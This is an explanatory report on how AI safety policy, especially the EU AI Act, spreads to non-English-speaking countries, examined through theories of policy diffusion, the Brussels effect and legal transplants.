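# How AI safety policy spreads to countries outside the English-speaking world

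## What AI safety policy is and where it comes from

AI safety policy is the body of laws, official guidance and public institutions through which governments try to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. These harms range from a hiring tool wrongly rejecting applicants to a highly capable model helping someone attack a power grid. Nearly all of this policy is recent. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide, entered into force in August 2024. By May 2026, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy*, a register it updates monthly, covered 68 countries.

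Governments that draft AI safety rules tend to look abroad first. Political scientists call the resulting influence policy diffusion, and they usually explain it by learning, emulation, coercion or competition. Before asking which of these brought a rule to Brazil or Kenya, it helps to know what rules exist, who wrote them and which are in force, since some of the best-known provisions do not yet bind anyone.

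### Application rules and frontier safety rules

AI safety policy consists roughly of two kinds of rules. Application rules govern particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit, and usually sort them into levels of risk. Frontier safety rules govern the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) and aim to prevent severe harms, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control over the system. A bank that scores loan applicants with a fairly simple model comes under application rules because of how it uses the model. A developer that trains a very large model comes under frontier safety rules even if nobody has decided what to use it for.

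| Element | Kind of rule | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Application | Heavier duties for uses that could do more harm |
| Banned uses | Application | Outright prohibition of listed practices |
| Impact assessment | Application | A study, before use, of how a system may affect people's rights |
| Human oversight | Application | A person able to monitor the system, overrule it or stop it |
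| Labelling | Application | Notice that someone is dealing with AI, or that AI made an image or text |
| Capability or compute trigger | Frontier | A line above which a model attracts extra duties |
| Model testing | Frontier | Evaluation for dangerous abilities, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Risk plan | Frontier | The developer's account of the severe risks and how it will reduce them |
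| Incident reporting | Frontier | Prompt notice to a public authority when something serious goes wrong |
| Safety institute | Frontier | A state body that tests advanced models and advises government |

The EU AI Act has a version of nearly everything in the table. It sorts AI applications into four levels of risk. The top level contains nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level covers high-risk uses, which the Commission illustrates with exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems only under certain conditions, including that people can effectively oversee the systems while they run. Some organisations that use these systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before deployment, update the assessment if relevant circumstances change, and notify the supervising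 authority of the results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The two lower levels carry light duties or none.

The Act calls frontier models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Because these are hard to measure, the law presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations), according to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Operations are easy to count, and a developer can estimate them before training starts, but they are a crude proxy because better algorithms get the same ability out of less computation. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to revise the threshold as the technology changes. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's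 *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55, reprinted in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, also requires the provider to test the model adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and track and report incidents.

The threshold in Article 51 is so high that it covers only a small group of developers, most of them American or Chinese. A government in Latin America or Africa that copied the article word for word would probably have no domestic company to apply it to. It could apply rules on credit scoring to domestic companies, since every country has lenders.

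### The EU's law and its moving dates

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the central requirements of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk AI. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers (Annex I). According to the recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards were late, national authorities were being set up slowly, and keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much.

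The Omnibus softened the duty on companies to train their staff in AI. They must now support "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. But the Omnibus also added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. That ban, the ninth on the Commission's list, takes effect in December 2026. The other eight have applied since February 2025.

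The frontier safety rules follow a separate timetable, which nobody has postponed. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. Uuk also relays a complaint from three civil society groups that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves and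 that the EU lacks the means to check. These groups want tougher enforcement and so have reason to stress the gap, but a few months of information requests are weak evidence against their complaint.

As of December 2026, the European model's bans and frontier duties are in force, but its high-risk rules, including human oversight and the impact assessment, do not yet apply. A legislature abroad that borrows the high-risk chapter may admire the drafting or want to please a trading partner, but it cannot cite results because there are none yet.

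### The United States, Britain and China

American federal policy on AI safety has changed with the president. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his new term (CGTN, 2026). The measures that replaced it are voluntary. A June 2026 order created a 30-day window in which developers can show their models to national security agencies before release, but it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads pre-release evaluations under agreements with the three companies.

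In September 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes independent audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, later reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

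Foreign governments would find this arrangement hard to copy. The framework behind the June order was still unpublished on 9 September, when the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to Trump asking for its release, so other governments could not yet copy it. The arrangement also depends on the president having ready access to the companies. American states offer more conventional models. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to an unreviewed summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but the proposal is not law.

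Britain has no general AI statute either. Existing regulators apply broad principles within their own sectors. Britain's distinctive contribution is the AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in November 2023, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test advanced models, largely through voluntary arrangements with the developers, and publish research on how to test them. Other governments have since set up their own safety institutes. Copying the British approach requires engineers, computing power and access to unreleased models, which most governments find harder to get than legal drafters.

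China regulates AI earlier and more narrowly than the EU, through administrative measures on particular kinds of service. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's register lists the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, as the country's comprehensive framework. It notes that government agencies issued them jointly and that they are not a formal act of the legislature. The measures apply to services open to the public. Much of the regulation concerns what a system produces. Providers are responsible for content, certain services must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms, and a further measure has required labels on AI-generated material since September 2025.

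### Shared principles and shared words

Many of these national texts draw on two international ones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which reaches far more countries. Both include principles of fairness, transparency, human oversight and accountability. Neither is binding or carries a penalty, which probably makes them easy to endorse.

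They also make it harder to trace where a rule came from. The EU took its definition of an "AI system" largely from the OECD's, so a bill elsewhere with the same definition might have taken it from either one.

Shared vocabulary can also mislead because governments may use the same word for different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which terms occur within fifteen words of each other more often than expected by chance in official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. Some of that difference comes from language, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers govern fundamentally different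 objects under the same name. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from word counts, and the American sample includes the Biden order that Trump has since revoked. The study gives reasonable support to a narrower point, that the word "safety" in a bill is weak evidence of whose idea of safety its drafters had in mind.

### The English-speaking core and the EU

In this report, the "English-speaking core" means mainly the United States and Britain, but also Canada, Australia and New Zealand. American companies build most of the leading models outside China, and much of the early research and advocacy on severe AI risk came from American and British universities, laboratories and charities. The term refers to a country's position in the field more than its language, so India, Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore count among the countries that AI safety policy reaches from elsewhere, even though they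 all legislate in English.

The EU lies outside this core but is the most important source of binding text, partly because it has written a complete statute, which neither Washington nor London has done. The law firm Cooley notes that the EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so an exporter in São Paulo may have to follow it whatever Brazil decides. The EU also publishes its regulations in 24 official languages, including Spanish, Portuguese and French, so a legislative adviser in Lima, Maputo or Dakar can work from an authoritative version without a translator. The Inter-Parliamentary Union already credits the Act with influencing legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye.

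### Civil law and common law

These countries also differ in their legal systems. In the civil law tradition, which grew out of Roman law and the European codes, the main source of law is legislation that tries to cover a field systematically, and judges apply it to individual cases. Most of continental Europe and Latin America follows this tradition, as do Japan, South Korea and much of French- and Portuguese-speaking Africa. In the common law tradition, which began in England and spread with its empire, decisions of higher courts bind lower ones, and a good deal of law, including most of the law of negligence, developed case by case. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore inherited this tradition. Many places, including South Africa and the Philippines, mix the two. The traditions are also less distinct in practice, since civil law judges pay attention to earlier rulings and common law parliaments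 pass long statutes. The difference still affects what a borrowed rule can rely on. A country that leaves AI mostly to existing law, as Britain does, relies on regulators and courts to apply existing duties to AI. A detailed code leaves judges less to decide but gives the agency that administers it more to do.

### Diffusion and convergence

Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, define diffusion as interdependence, meaning that choices in one place influence choices in another. Convergence means only that policies become more similar over time. Diffusion may cause convergence, but so may a common pressure to which each government responds separately. Maggetti and Gilardi compare this second case to people opening umbrellas because it starts to rain, not because they are copying each other.

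Countries may pass similar AI laws because they face the same problems, without copying each other. The same chatbots and image generators reached most of the world within months of each other, and so did the same abuses. Colombia enacted heavier penalties for AI-based identity fraud, including deepfakes, in July 2025. Bahrain's upper house received a bill against deepfakes that November, and Cyprus adopted its own law in March 2026. The similar timing and subject are not evidence by themselves that anyone in Bahrain had read the Colombian law. The evidence of influence is stronger for Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, which the Inter-Parliamentary Union describes as inspired by the EU AI Act and whose risk-based structure is harder to explain as coincidence. Even there, a firm claim of diffusion needs more than resemblance, such as shared wording or drafters' statements about their sources.

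Diffusion can also happen without convergence. A government may study the EU's law closely and decide to write a much lighter one, in which case the EU has influenced its choice but the policies have not converged. Gilardi (2016) adds that diffusion research is more about the process than the outcome, and can cover how policies are abandoned as well as adopted. A legislature that shelves its own high-risk chapter because the EU delayed the original is therefore also an example of diffusion.

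## Four explanations of why governments copy one another

Brazil's AI bill resembles the EU's AI Act, but the resemblance alone doesn't show why the drafters looked to the EU. They may have found the EU's reasoning convincing, wanted Brazil to be seen as a serious regulator, or worried about access to the European market. The usual explanations are learning, emulation, competition and coercion. The list comes from *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett 2006), the opening article of a journal symposium on how free markets and democracy spread in the late twentieth century. In all four explanations, one country's earlier decision changes another government's reasons for acting.

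The alternative to diffusion is that each government decided alone, in response to its own voters, companies and problems. Simmons and colleagues treat this as the default, so a researcher who claims diffusion must show that domestic conditions alone cannot predict who adopts a policy and when. A graph of adoptions over time is rarely enough to identify the cause. Privatization, open capital markets and democracy all spread along an S-shaped curve, in which a few countries moved first, many followed quickly, and adoption then levelled off. More than one of the four mechanisms could produce that shape.

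### Learning

A government that learns treats another country's policy as evidence. After one country adopts a rule, officials elsewhere study the results, change their minds about what the rule does, and adopt it if it now looks good enough. In the strictest version, officials start with an estimate of how likely the policy is to work and revise that estimate as data arrive, which statisticians call Bayesian updating. Simmons and colleagues point out that a government can still draw the wrong lesson from another country's experience.

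According to Maggetti and Gilardi, a policy's success can mean that it reached its goals, was easy to implement or won political support. A government could sensibly learn about any of these.

If governments are learning from one another, they should adopt a policy after seeing its results elsewhere, and sooner when those results are good. They should also keep the provisions that worked and drop those that failed. Adopting a policy before it has results counts against learning, and so does ignoring bad results. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons's book on why governments copy one another, summarizes a study by Lee and Strang that found such indifference in public-sector job cuts. Governments cut more jobs after seeing evidence that cuts had helped other economies, but they ignored evidence that larger public sectors had helped, which contradicted what economists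 had told them to expect.

### Emulation

In emulation, a government adopts a policy because it sees it as what a respectable state does. Leading countries, international organisations and professional communities first establish the policy as appropriate. Other governments then adopt it to fit in, or follow countries they regard as peers because of a shared language, religion or history. Maggetti and Gilardi describe this process as a shift in the burden of proof. At first, advocates have to justify the new policy, but once enough countries have accepted it, opponents have to explain why their own country should be an exception.

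Emulators don't need to wait for results, so adoptions can speed up because many governments have already adopted the policy. Emulators also tend to copy labels and general structure more faithfully than anything that requires money or staff. Strang and Chang, cited by Simmons and colleagues, found that many countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but only the developed ones then spent more on welfare. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) gives the example of Ghana, which adopted inflation targeting, a highly respected monetary policy, with a target of 7 to 9 percent in 2009, but prices rose by more than 19 percent that year.

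Expert communities can spread a policy even where money is at stake. Kogut and Macpherson found that countries with more American-trained economists were more likely to privatize state companies. They also checked that governments had not simply hired these economists because they already wanted to privatize.

A government that ignored its peers, or adopted the policy only after checking that it worked, would be evidence against emulation. In practice, emulation is hard to refute, partly because researchers often turn to it when the other explanations fail. *Theorizing policy diffusion* (Blatter, Portmann and Rausis, 2021) calls it a residual category. A study can't show emulation just by ruling out learning and competition.

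### Competition

Governments sometimes copy a rival to compete with it. When another country makes a change that investors or buyers like, such as lowering a tax or simplifying a licence, companies move there or threaten to, and the government copies the change for fear of losing jobs. The pressure to do so usually comes from exporters, investors and the ministries that deal with them.

Simmons and colleagues infer from this that governments would follow their economic equals more than the great powers. A copper exporter, for example, would watch other copper exporters. It would also act quickly, and only on policies that affect costs or returns within a few years. Developing countries' investment treaties fit this prediction well. Garrett and colleagues report that countries were more likely to sign one when others with similar trading partners had done so.

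Competition can strengthen rules, though the more common fear is a race to the bottom, in which it weakens them. When California set strict standards for car emissions, manufacturers met them to keep the market. Researchers now call the upward pull of a large market with strict rules the "California effect."

Competition can also spread a policy when the rivalry is only perceived. Nearly all Swiss cantons have abolished or sharply cut inheritance taxes since the 1980s, and the main argument in their parliaments was that rich elderly people would otherwise move to a canton with lower taxes. Brülhart and Parchet, whose study Gilardi and Wasserfallen discuss, looked for such moves and found no link between the tax and where these people lived. Competition still explains the tax cuts, because the politicians believed they were competing. A researcher therefore has to find out whom officials regarded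 as rivals. Competition is an unlikely explanation if nobody in the debate mentioned investment, or if the country copied one it shares no market with.

### Coercion, and whether it is diffusion

In coercion, a stronger state or an international body uses rewards or penalties to get a weaker government to adopt a policy it would not otherwise have chosen. Coercion can also take softer forms, as when a large country changes its own policy so drastically that smaller ones have little choice but to follow, even without being asked.

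Simmons and colleagues require a researcher who claims coercion to identify the powerful actor, show that it wanted the policy and trace how it applied pressure. Adoption should also be more common among countries that depend heavily on that actor. The timing of adoption should track negotiations and deadlines, and the policy's content should match the actor's demands. A draft written before anyone applied pressure would be evidence against coercion.

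Some leading researchers don't regard coercion as diffusion. Maggetti and Gilardi exclude it because they understand diffusion as a process that no central actor coordinates. Gilardi and Wasserfallen argued in 2017 that a coerced government passively turns pressure into policy, so its own reasons don't explain why it adopted the policy. However, *The politics of policy diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen 2019) lists coercion among four mechanisms. Blatter and colleagues go further and argue that no theory of diffusion can leave out unequal power. Among constitutional democracies, they would focus on inequality that has a legal basis, such as the conditions the EU sets for membership or market access.

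This disagreement is partly about terminology, but the claim that coerced governments are passive seems too strong, since they bargain, delay and choose what to concede. Some even welcome the pressure. Vreeland, whom Simmons and colleagues cite, argues that governments often take loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) because they want someone else to impose the conditions. Coercion should also stay on the list for AI policy because a researcher who leaves it out may attribute a law to learning when the legislature was meeting a trading partner's demand.

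Garrett and colleagues found strong support for competition and emulation in the policies they studied, but little for coercion or strict learning. That ranking may not carry over to AI, because their competition results come from taxes, investment treaties and capital controls, where an investor can easily work out what a policy is worth. It's much harder to work out what a duty to test AI models is worth to a country that has no company building them.

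### Mental shortcuts in Latin American pension reform

In 1981 Chile replaced its state pension system, which used workers' contributions to pay current pensioners, with private accounts in which workers save for their own retirement. From 1992, thirteen Latin American countries passed laws to introduce private pensions. Many scholars attributed these laws to pressure from the World Bank. Weyland (2006) disagreed in *External Pressures and International Norms in Latin American Pension Reform*, based on field research in Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru. Chilean advisers had raised interest in private pensions between 1989 and 1991, before the Bank became heavily involved in pensions in 1992.

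The Bank also pressed hardest where it met resistance. It pressured Costa Rica, which made only a cautious partial reform, and Brazil, which rejected private pensions. It hardly needed to push Bolivia, El Salvador or Peru, which were already willing. Across the five countries, those under more pressure reformed less. This makes it harder to test for coercion, because a simple comparison would suggest that pressure prevents reform, when in fact the Bank put more pressure on governments that were already reluctant.

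Weyland's own explanation is that governments learn from one another, but in a hurried and lopsided way. *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform* bases this explanation on three mental shortcuts that psychologists have documented in laboratory experiments.

Availability is the tendency to give too much weight to information that is vivid or close at hand, as when people fear flying more than driving after a plane crash. Bolivia's budget director was looking for ways to control the growing cost of pensions when she heard José Piñera, the architect of Chile's pension reform, speak at a business conference. The talk convinced her that privatization was the answer. In El Salvador, a Chilean consultant hired to advise on moderate repairs to the old pension system went beyond that brief and presented Chile's private system. There was little discussion of the alternatives being developed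 in Europe.

Representativeness leads people to draw large conclusions from small or superficial similarities. Chile's pension funds earned excellent returns in their first years, and its economy was growing fast. Many officials elsewhere concluded that the new system was inherently better than the old and had caused much of the growth, although a few good years in one country were too little evidence for either conclusion.

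Anchoring means staying too close to a starting point. People who see 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 guess a much larger product than people who see the same numbers in ascending order. Reformers who began from a Chilean draft made minor changes but mostly kept its core, the compulsory private fund.

Bolivia, El Salvador and Peru copied Chile's pension model most closely, even though their small formal labour markets and thin capital markets made them the least like Chile. They also had fewer pension specialists, and high turnover meant officials had to act fast to achieve anything. Costa Rica and Brazil had more expertise, considered more options and departed further from the model.

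The political scientist Meseguer has questioned how much of this copying requires mental shortcuts. She modelled decisions to open trade as fully rational learning and found that governments would still pay special attention to neighbours and to good performers. A neighbour's experience may be more relevant, so regional clustering doesn't show whether governments learned carefully. Weyland's better evidence is about how governments reached their decisions: who met whom, what alternatives officials examined and how much they adapted the model to local conditions. This evidence comes from five countries and relies partly on participants' memories, but it fits the awkward fact that the countries least suited to the model copied it the most.

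Governments seem prone to these shortcuts when they write AI law. The EU's AI Act is famous and easy to consult, whereas a well-designed guideline from a small country may be neither. A legislature that starts from the Act's four levels of risk will probably end with something similar, even after many amendments. A minister who notices that the United States has both light federal rules and the leading AI companies may too quickly conclude that the rules produced the companies.

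### How politics filters learning

Even a well-informed government may learn selectively. Gilardi and Wasserfallen argue that politicians interpret foreign evidence according to their ideology and care at least as much about votes as about results. A conservative government, for instance, tends to notice evidence that welfare cuts elsewhere helped growth and did not lose votes, and to overlook evidence to the contrary.

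One example is the burqa ban in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where almost everyone who wore a burqa was a rich tourist from the Middle East. In a referendum, 65.4 percent of voters approved the ban. Politicians in other cantons quickly proposed similar laws, and campaigners launched a national initiative. They had learned from the Ticino vote that the idea was popular, but little about whether the ban solved any problem.

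Foreign examples also change which ideas sound acceptable, even before anyone drafts a bill. A legislator who proposes testing AI models before release will sound less eccentric once a large country has done so, even if the results are still unknown.

Politicians can easily interpret the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules to fit what they already believe. A minister who dislikes regulation can take it as an admission that the rules were unworkable, while one who likes regulation can reply that the drafting was fine and the standards were merely late. The political account is persuasive, but it makes learning harder to test, since almost any reaction to foreign news can be counted as learning. The most informative cases are those in which politicians changed course after evidence they didn't want.

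### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, sets out her conditions for it. The EU needs a large consumer market, the administrative capacity to regulate it and a willingness to set strict standards. Producers must also find it hard to take their business elsewhere (inelasticity) and impractical or too expensive to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else (non-divisibility).

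Where these conditions hold, a company may find it cheapest to follow the EU's rules everywhere. This de facto effect requires no decision by other governments. In the de jure effect, other states write similar rules into their own law. The EU's 2018 data protection regulation, the GDPR, is the best-known case of both. Apple and Google applied its standards worldwide, and Brazil passed a similar law.

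The Brussels effect is better understood as an outcome of these mechanisms than as a fifth one. A state that copies the EU because of the EU's reputation is emulating it. A state that copies the EU to secure the free flow of data from Europe is responding to an incentive the EU controls, which is closer to coercion. Competition may also play a part if the state's rivals already receive data freely.

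In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that the AI Act would have both effects. Crum calls them particularly confident and their study an extensive inventory of the ways EU rules might reach companies and legislatures abroad. They were writing about a draft that did not yet include the chapter on general-purpose models, which now contains the EU's frontier safety rules.

Crum doubts that AI will repeat the history of data protection. He argues that the risks of AI are more uncertain than those of earlier digital technology, and that companies want regulation because customers would otherwise not trust their products. He also expects the market to be more fragmented than that for internet platforms. Users can replace one AI model with another fairly easily, and a supplier can adapt a product for each country, so non-divisibility does not hold. He reads the Act as mostly a set of procedures.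 It leaves much of the substance to technical standards and codes of practice that others have yet to write, which makes it awkward to copy whole, although a foreign legislature could easily copy its list of bans.

He proposes "experimentalist governance" instead, a theory from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It describes jurisdictions that face the same problem and share broad goals, but don't know which tools work best and have no common rule-maker. Each tries its own approach, watches how the others fare, borrows selectively and revises. Under this theory, the EU would be one of several experimenters and would take ideas from abroad as well as supply them.

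Crum's argument about divisibility is convincing for application rules but less so for frontier safety rules. A bank can score loan applicants with one system in Germany and another in Peru, and Peru's rules will matter more to the Peruvian system than Europe's. But a frontier developer trains one large model and sells it in many countries, so the cost of testing it for dangerous abilities hardly depends on how many countries require the test. The most capable models also still come from a handful of companies, so their market looks more like the concentrated one the GDPR regulated than the dispersed one Crum expected. Developers can still vary a model's safeguards by country or release it later in Europe. On balance, the 2022 forecast of a de facto effect now looks more plausible for the frontier rules, which did not exist then, than for many of the uses the original draft covered.

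Such an effect would have limits for countries outside the EU. If a developer tests its model to satisfy the EU, people in Nairobi may be somewhat safer, but the Kenyan government gains no right to see the results.

The record so far partly supports experimentalism. Crum described the Act as open to revision, and within a year the EU had postponed its central chapter. But the EU was reacting to its own difficulties, and Crum's theory also requires it to learn from others. He cites the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as evidence of shared goals, but notes that the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The theory is also fairly hard to disprove from outcomes alone, because it allows regulators either to converge on what works or to stay different because their circumstances differ. A test would have to look for the process, such as regulators reviewing each other's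 results and then amending their own rules because of them.

### One bill, several explanations

Suppose the legislature of a country with no frontier developer is considering a bill that would require companies to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them there. For each explanation, the table lists what a researcher might find in the drafts, hearings and correspondence if that explanation were mostly right.

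| Explanation | What the record would contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Questions to foreign testers about what their tests caught and cost; changes to the draft after they answer | A vote before any foreign results exist, with nobody asking for them |
| Emulation | Appeals to international best practice and lists of countries that already have the duty; a copied threshold, but no budget for testers | Sponsors who ignore foreign models, or who redesign the duty around local needs |
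| Competition | A ministry memo comparing named rivals; warnings from investors; a weaker duty soon after a rival rejects one | No mention of investment, or a model taken from a country that is not a rival |
| Coercion | A demand in trade or loan talks; a clause that matches it; a vote close to the deadline | A draft that predates the demand, or little dependence on the state that made it |
| Independent decision | A local incident, local expert advice and wording from existing domestic law | Distinctive foreign wording, or sponsors who name a foreign source |

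Competition and coercion may lead mainly to deletions from a bill like this. A government that fears losing a data centre, or receives a complaint from a larger trading partner, will probably remove the testing duty or make it voluntary. The final statute may then show no sign of this influence, so a researcher has to compare it with earlier drafts and look at bills that failed.

The same document can also fit two explanations. If a British official testifies about model testing, legislators may be weighing evidence or borrowing prestige. It helps to ask whether they would have dropped the duty if the official had reported that the tests were useless. Simmons and colleagues concede that learning and emulation overlap when governments learn from a few familiar countries. They see a similar overlap in the IMF's influence, which may come from its loan conditions or from the standing of its ideas.

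Public records are probably biased as well. Ministers look better saying that the government studied the evidence than saying that it gave in to a threat or followed a fashion, and trade negotiators often work in private. Hearings and official reports will therefore tend to overstate learning and understate coercion. Researchers should give more weight to admissions that embarrass the speaker.

### What there is to learn from

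Garrett and colleagues warn that learning theory may not apply directly to policies without clearly observable results. AI safety rules have almost no such results so far, because even the EU's are too new for anyone to show that they have prevented harm.

Governments will learn only slowly from the passage of time whether frontier safety rules work, because the rules aim to prevent rare events. To use invented numbers, suppose a legislator thinks a testing duty is equally likely to do nothing or to halve a country's yearly chance of a severe AI incident, from 4 percent to 2 percent. A year without an incident has a probability of 0.98 if the duty works and 0.96 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, one such year multiplies the odds that the duty works by 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02, which raises the legislator's confidence from 50 percent to 50.5 percent. After five years without an incident, it is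 about 53 percent.

Ten countries with the same duty and five quiet years each would raise it to about 74 percent, but only if their experiences were independent. They wouldn't be, because much the same models are sold in all of them. If a developer makes a model safer to satisfy one government, countries without the duty benefit too, so comparing the two groups will understate the duty's effect.

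Governments can learn other things sooner. The EU has already produced evidence on implementation, one of the kinds of success that Maggetti and Gilardi distinguish. Its delay suggests that a legislature should wait until the standards and the supervising authorities are ready before setting a starting date for high-risk duties. Testing bodies can also report what it costs to evaluate a model, how many specialists it takes and whether developers grant enough access. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a test found a dangerous ability and the developer fixed the problem before release. If the developer or the testers published such a case, a foreign legislature would learn more from it than from several years without incident.

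## What happens to a rule when it enters another legal system

A legislature that adopts a foreign rule still has to make it work under its own law. Comparative lawyers call a rule that has moved between legal systems a legal transplant. The comparative lawyer Graziadei recounts that the idea became central to the field after the legal historian Alan Watson published *Legal Transplants* in 1974. Comparative lawyers still disagree about how much of a rule survives the move. A country can copy the text of the EU's AI Act quickly and for almost nothing, but not the courts, agencies and standards bodies that the EU's drafters took for granted.

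### Whether rules can move at all

Watson believed that rules move easily and that most legal change comes from borrowing. For example, rules on the property of married couples passed from the Visigoths to the Iberian peninsula, then from Spain to California, and from there to other western US states. He concluded that a country's law has no close tie to its society, and that a single basic code of private law for the Western world would be fairly easy to write. Teubner (1998) explains in *Legal Irritants* that Watson attributed the borrowing to professional habit, since lawyers have to argue from authority and an existing foreign rule provides it.

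Legrand takes the opposite view in *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the Portuguese version of an essay that appeared in English in 1997. He argues that a rule consists of both its words and the meaning that a legal community gives them. Lawyers learn that meaning through their language, upbringing and training, and Legrand even regards every English child as a common-law lawyer in the making. When the words move abroad, people with different training give them a different meaning. Since the original meaning was part of the rule, Legrand concludes that transplants are impossible.

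Watson and Legrand disagree over attempts to unify English and Scottish contract law. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission reported that the English and Scottish teams had approached what looked like common ground with opposite habits of thought. Legrand considers these habits part of the rules, but Watson found the worry about them too academic because practising lawyers and businesspeople notice only differences in the rules.

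Legrand's conclusion depends heavily on his definition of a rule. If a rule includes everything its home lawyers understand by it, then no rule can move intact, however small or serious the change in meaning. Watson accepts that a borrowed rule works differently in its new legal system. The remaining dispute is over how much the difference matters, which probably varies from rule to rule.

### Political fit

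*On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund, 1974) places legal rules on a scale by how easily they transfer. At one end are rules like a carburettor, which works in any car of the right model, and at the other are rules like a transplanted kidney, which the new body may reject. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu thought that one nation's laws would suit another only by great coincidence, because climate, religion, customs and trade all shaped them. Kahn-Freund believed that industrial life had reduced most of these differences, but that political differences had grown. Lawmakers who want to borrow a rule should therefore ask which institutions and organised groups sustain it in its home country, and whether their counterparts in the new country would accept it.

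Kahn-Freund notes that Britain accepted international rules on the carriage of goods by sea but refused the conventions of 1930 and 1931 on bills of exchange and cheques, largely because its lawyers were attached to the country's own code of 1882. Divorce law moved freely from Australia and New Zealand to England, though Montesquieu would have expected it not to. Kahn-Freund was most critical of Britain's attempt to import American rules on collective labour relations in 1971. Most British unions refused to register under the new law, and Parliament repealed it three years later.

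A duty to label AI-generated images needs little from the surrounding legal system, so it is close to the carburettor on Kahn-Freund's scale of how easily laws transfer. The EU's chapter on high-risk AI depends more on that system, which puts it closer to the kidney. Saverino, Trigo Kramcsak and da Rosa Lazarotto note in *The Rise of AI Authorities* (2026) that lobbying by technology companies, other industries and member states produced significant exemptions in the AI Act. A legislature that copies the whole text also copies these concessions, even though the interest groups that won them may not exist in its own country.

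### Irritants, translations and creative misreadings

Teubner finds the word "transplant" misleading because it suggests that the host system must either accept or reject the rule. He prefers "legal irritant", a foreign rule that disturbs the law around it and acquires a new meaning as lawyers respond. His example is good faith in British law. In 1992, Britain's highest court called a duty to negotiate in good faith unworkable. Two years later, Britain implemented an EU directive that makes a term in a consumer contract unfair if, contrary to good faith, it puts the consumer at a heavy disadvantage.

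German judges and professors had spent most of the twentieth century developing good faith into an elaborate system of doctrines that let courts add duties to a contract, limit rights under it or even rewrite it after an upheaval. Teubner predicted that British judges would instead work out what good faith requires in familiar relationships, such as landlord and tenant. He was roughly right. Since 2013 some English judges have read a duty of good faith into long-term contracts that depend on cooperation, but English law still has no general duty.

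Teubner also thought that Kahn-Freund, who was writing during the Cold War, had put too much weight on politics. Some rules are closely tied to the economy, technology or medicine, and fail unless that field changes as well. Frontier safety rules seem to be among them, since a government may have strong political reasons to test advanced models but nobody able to do it.

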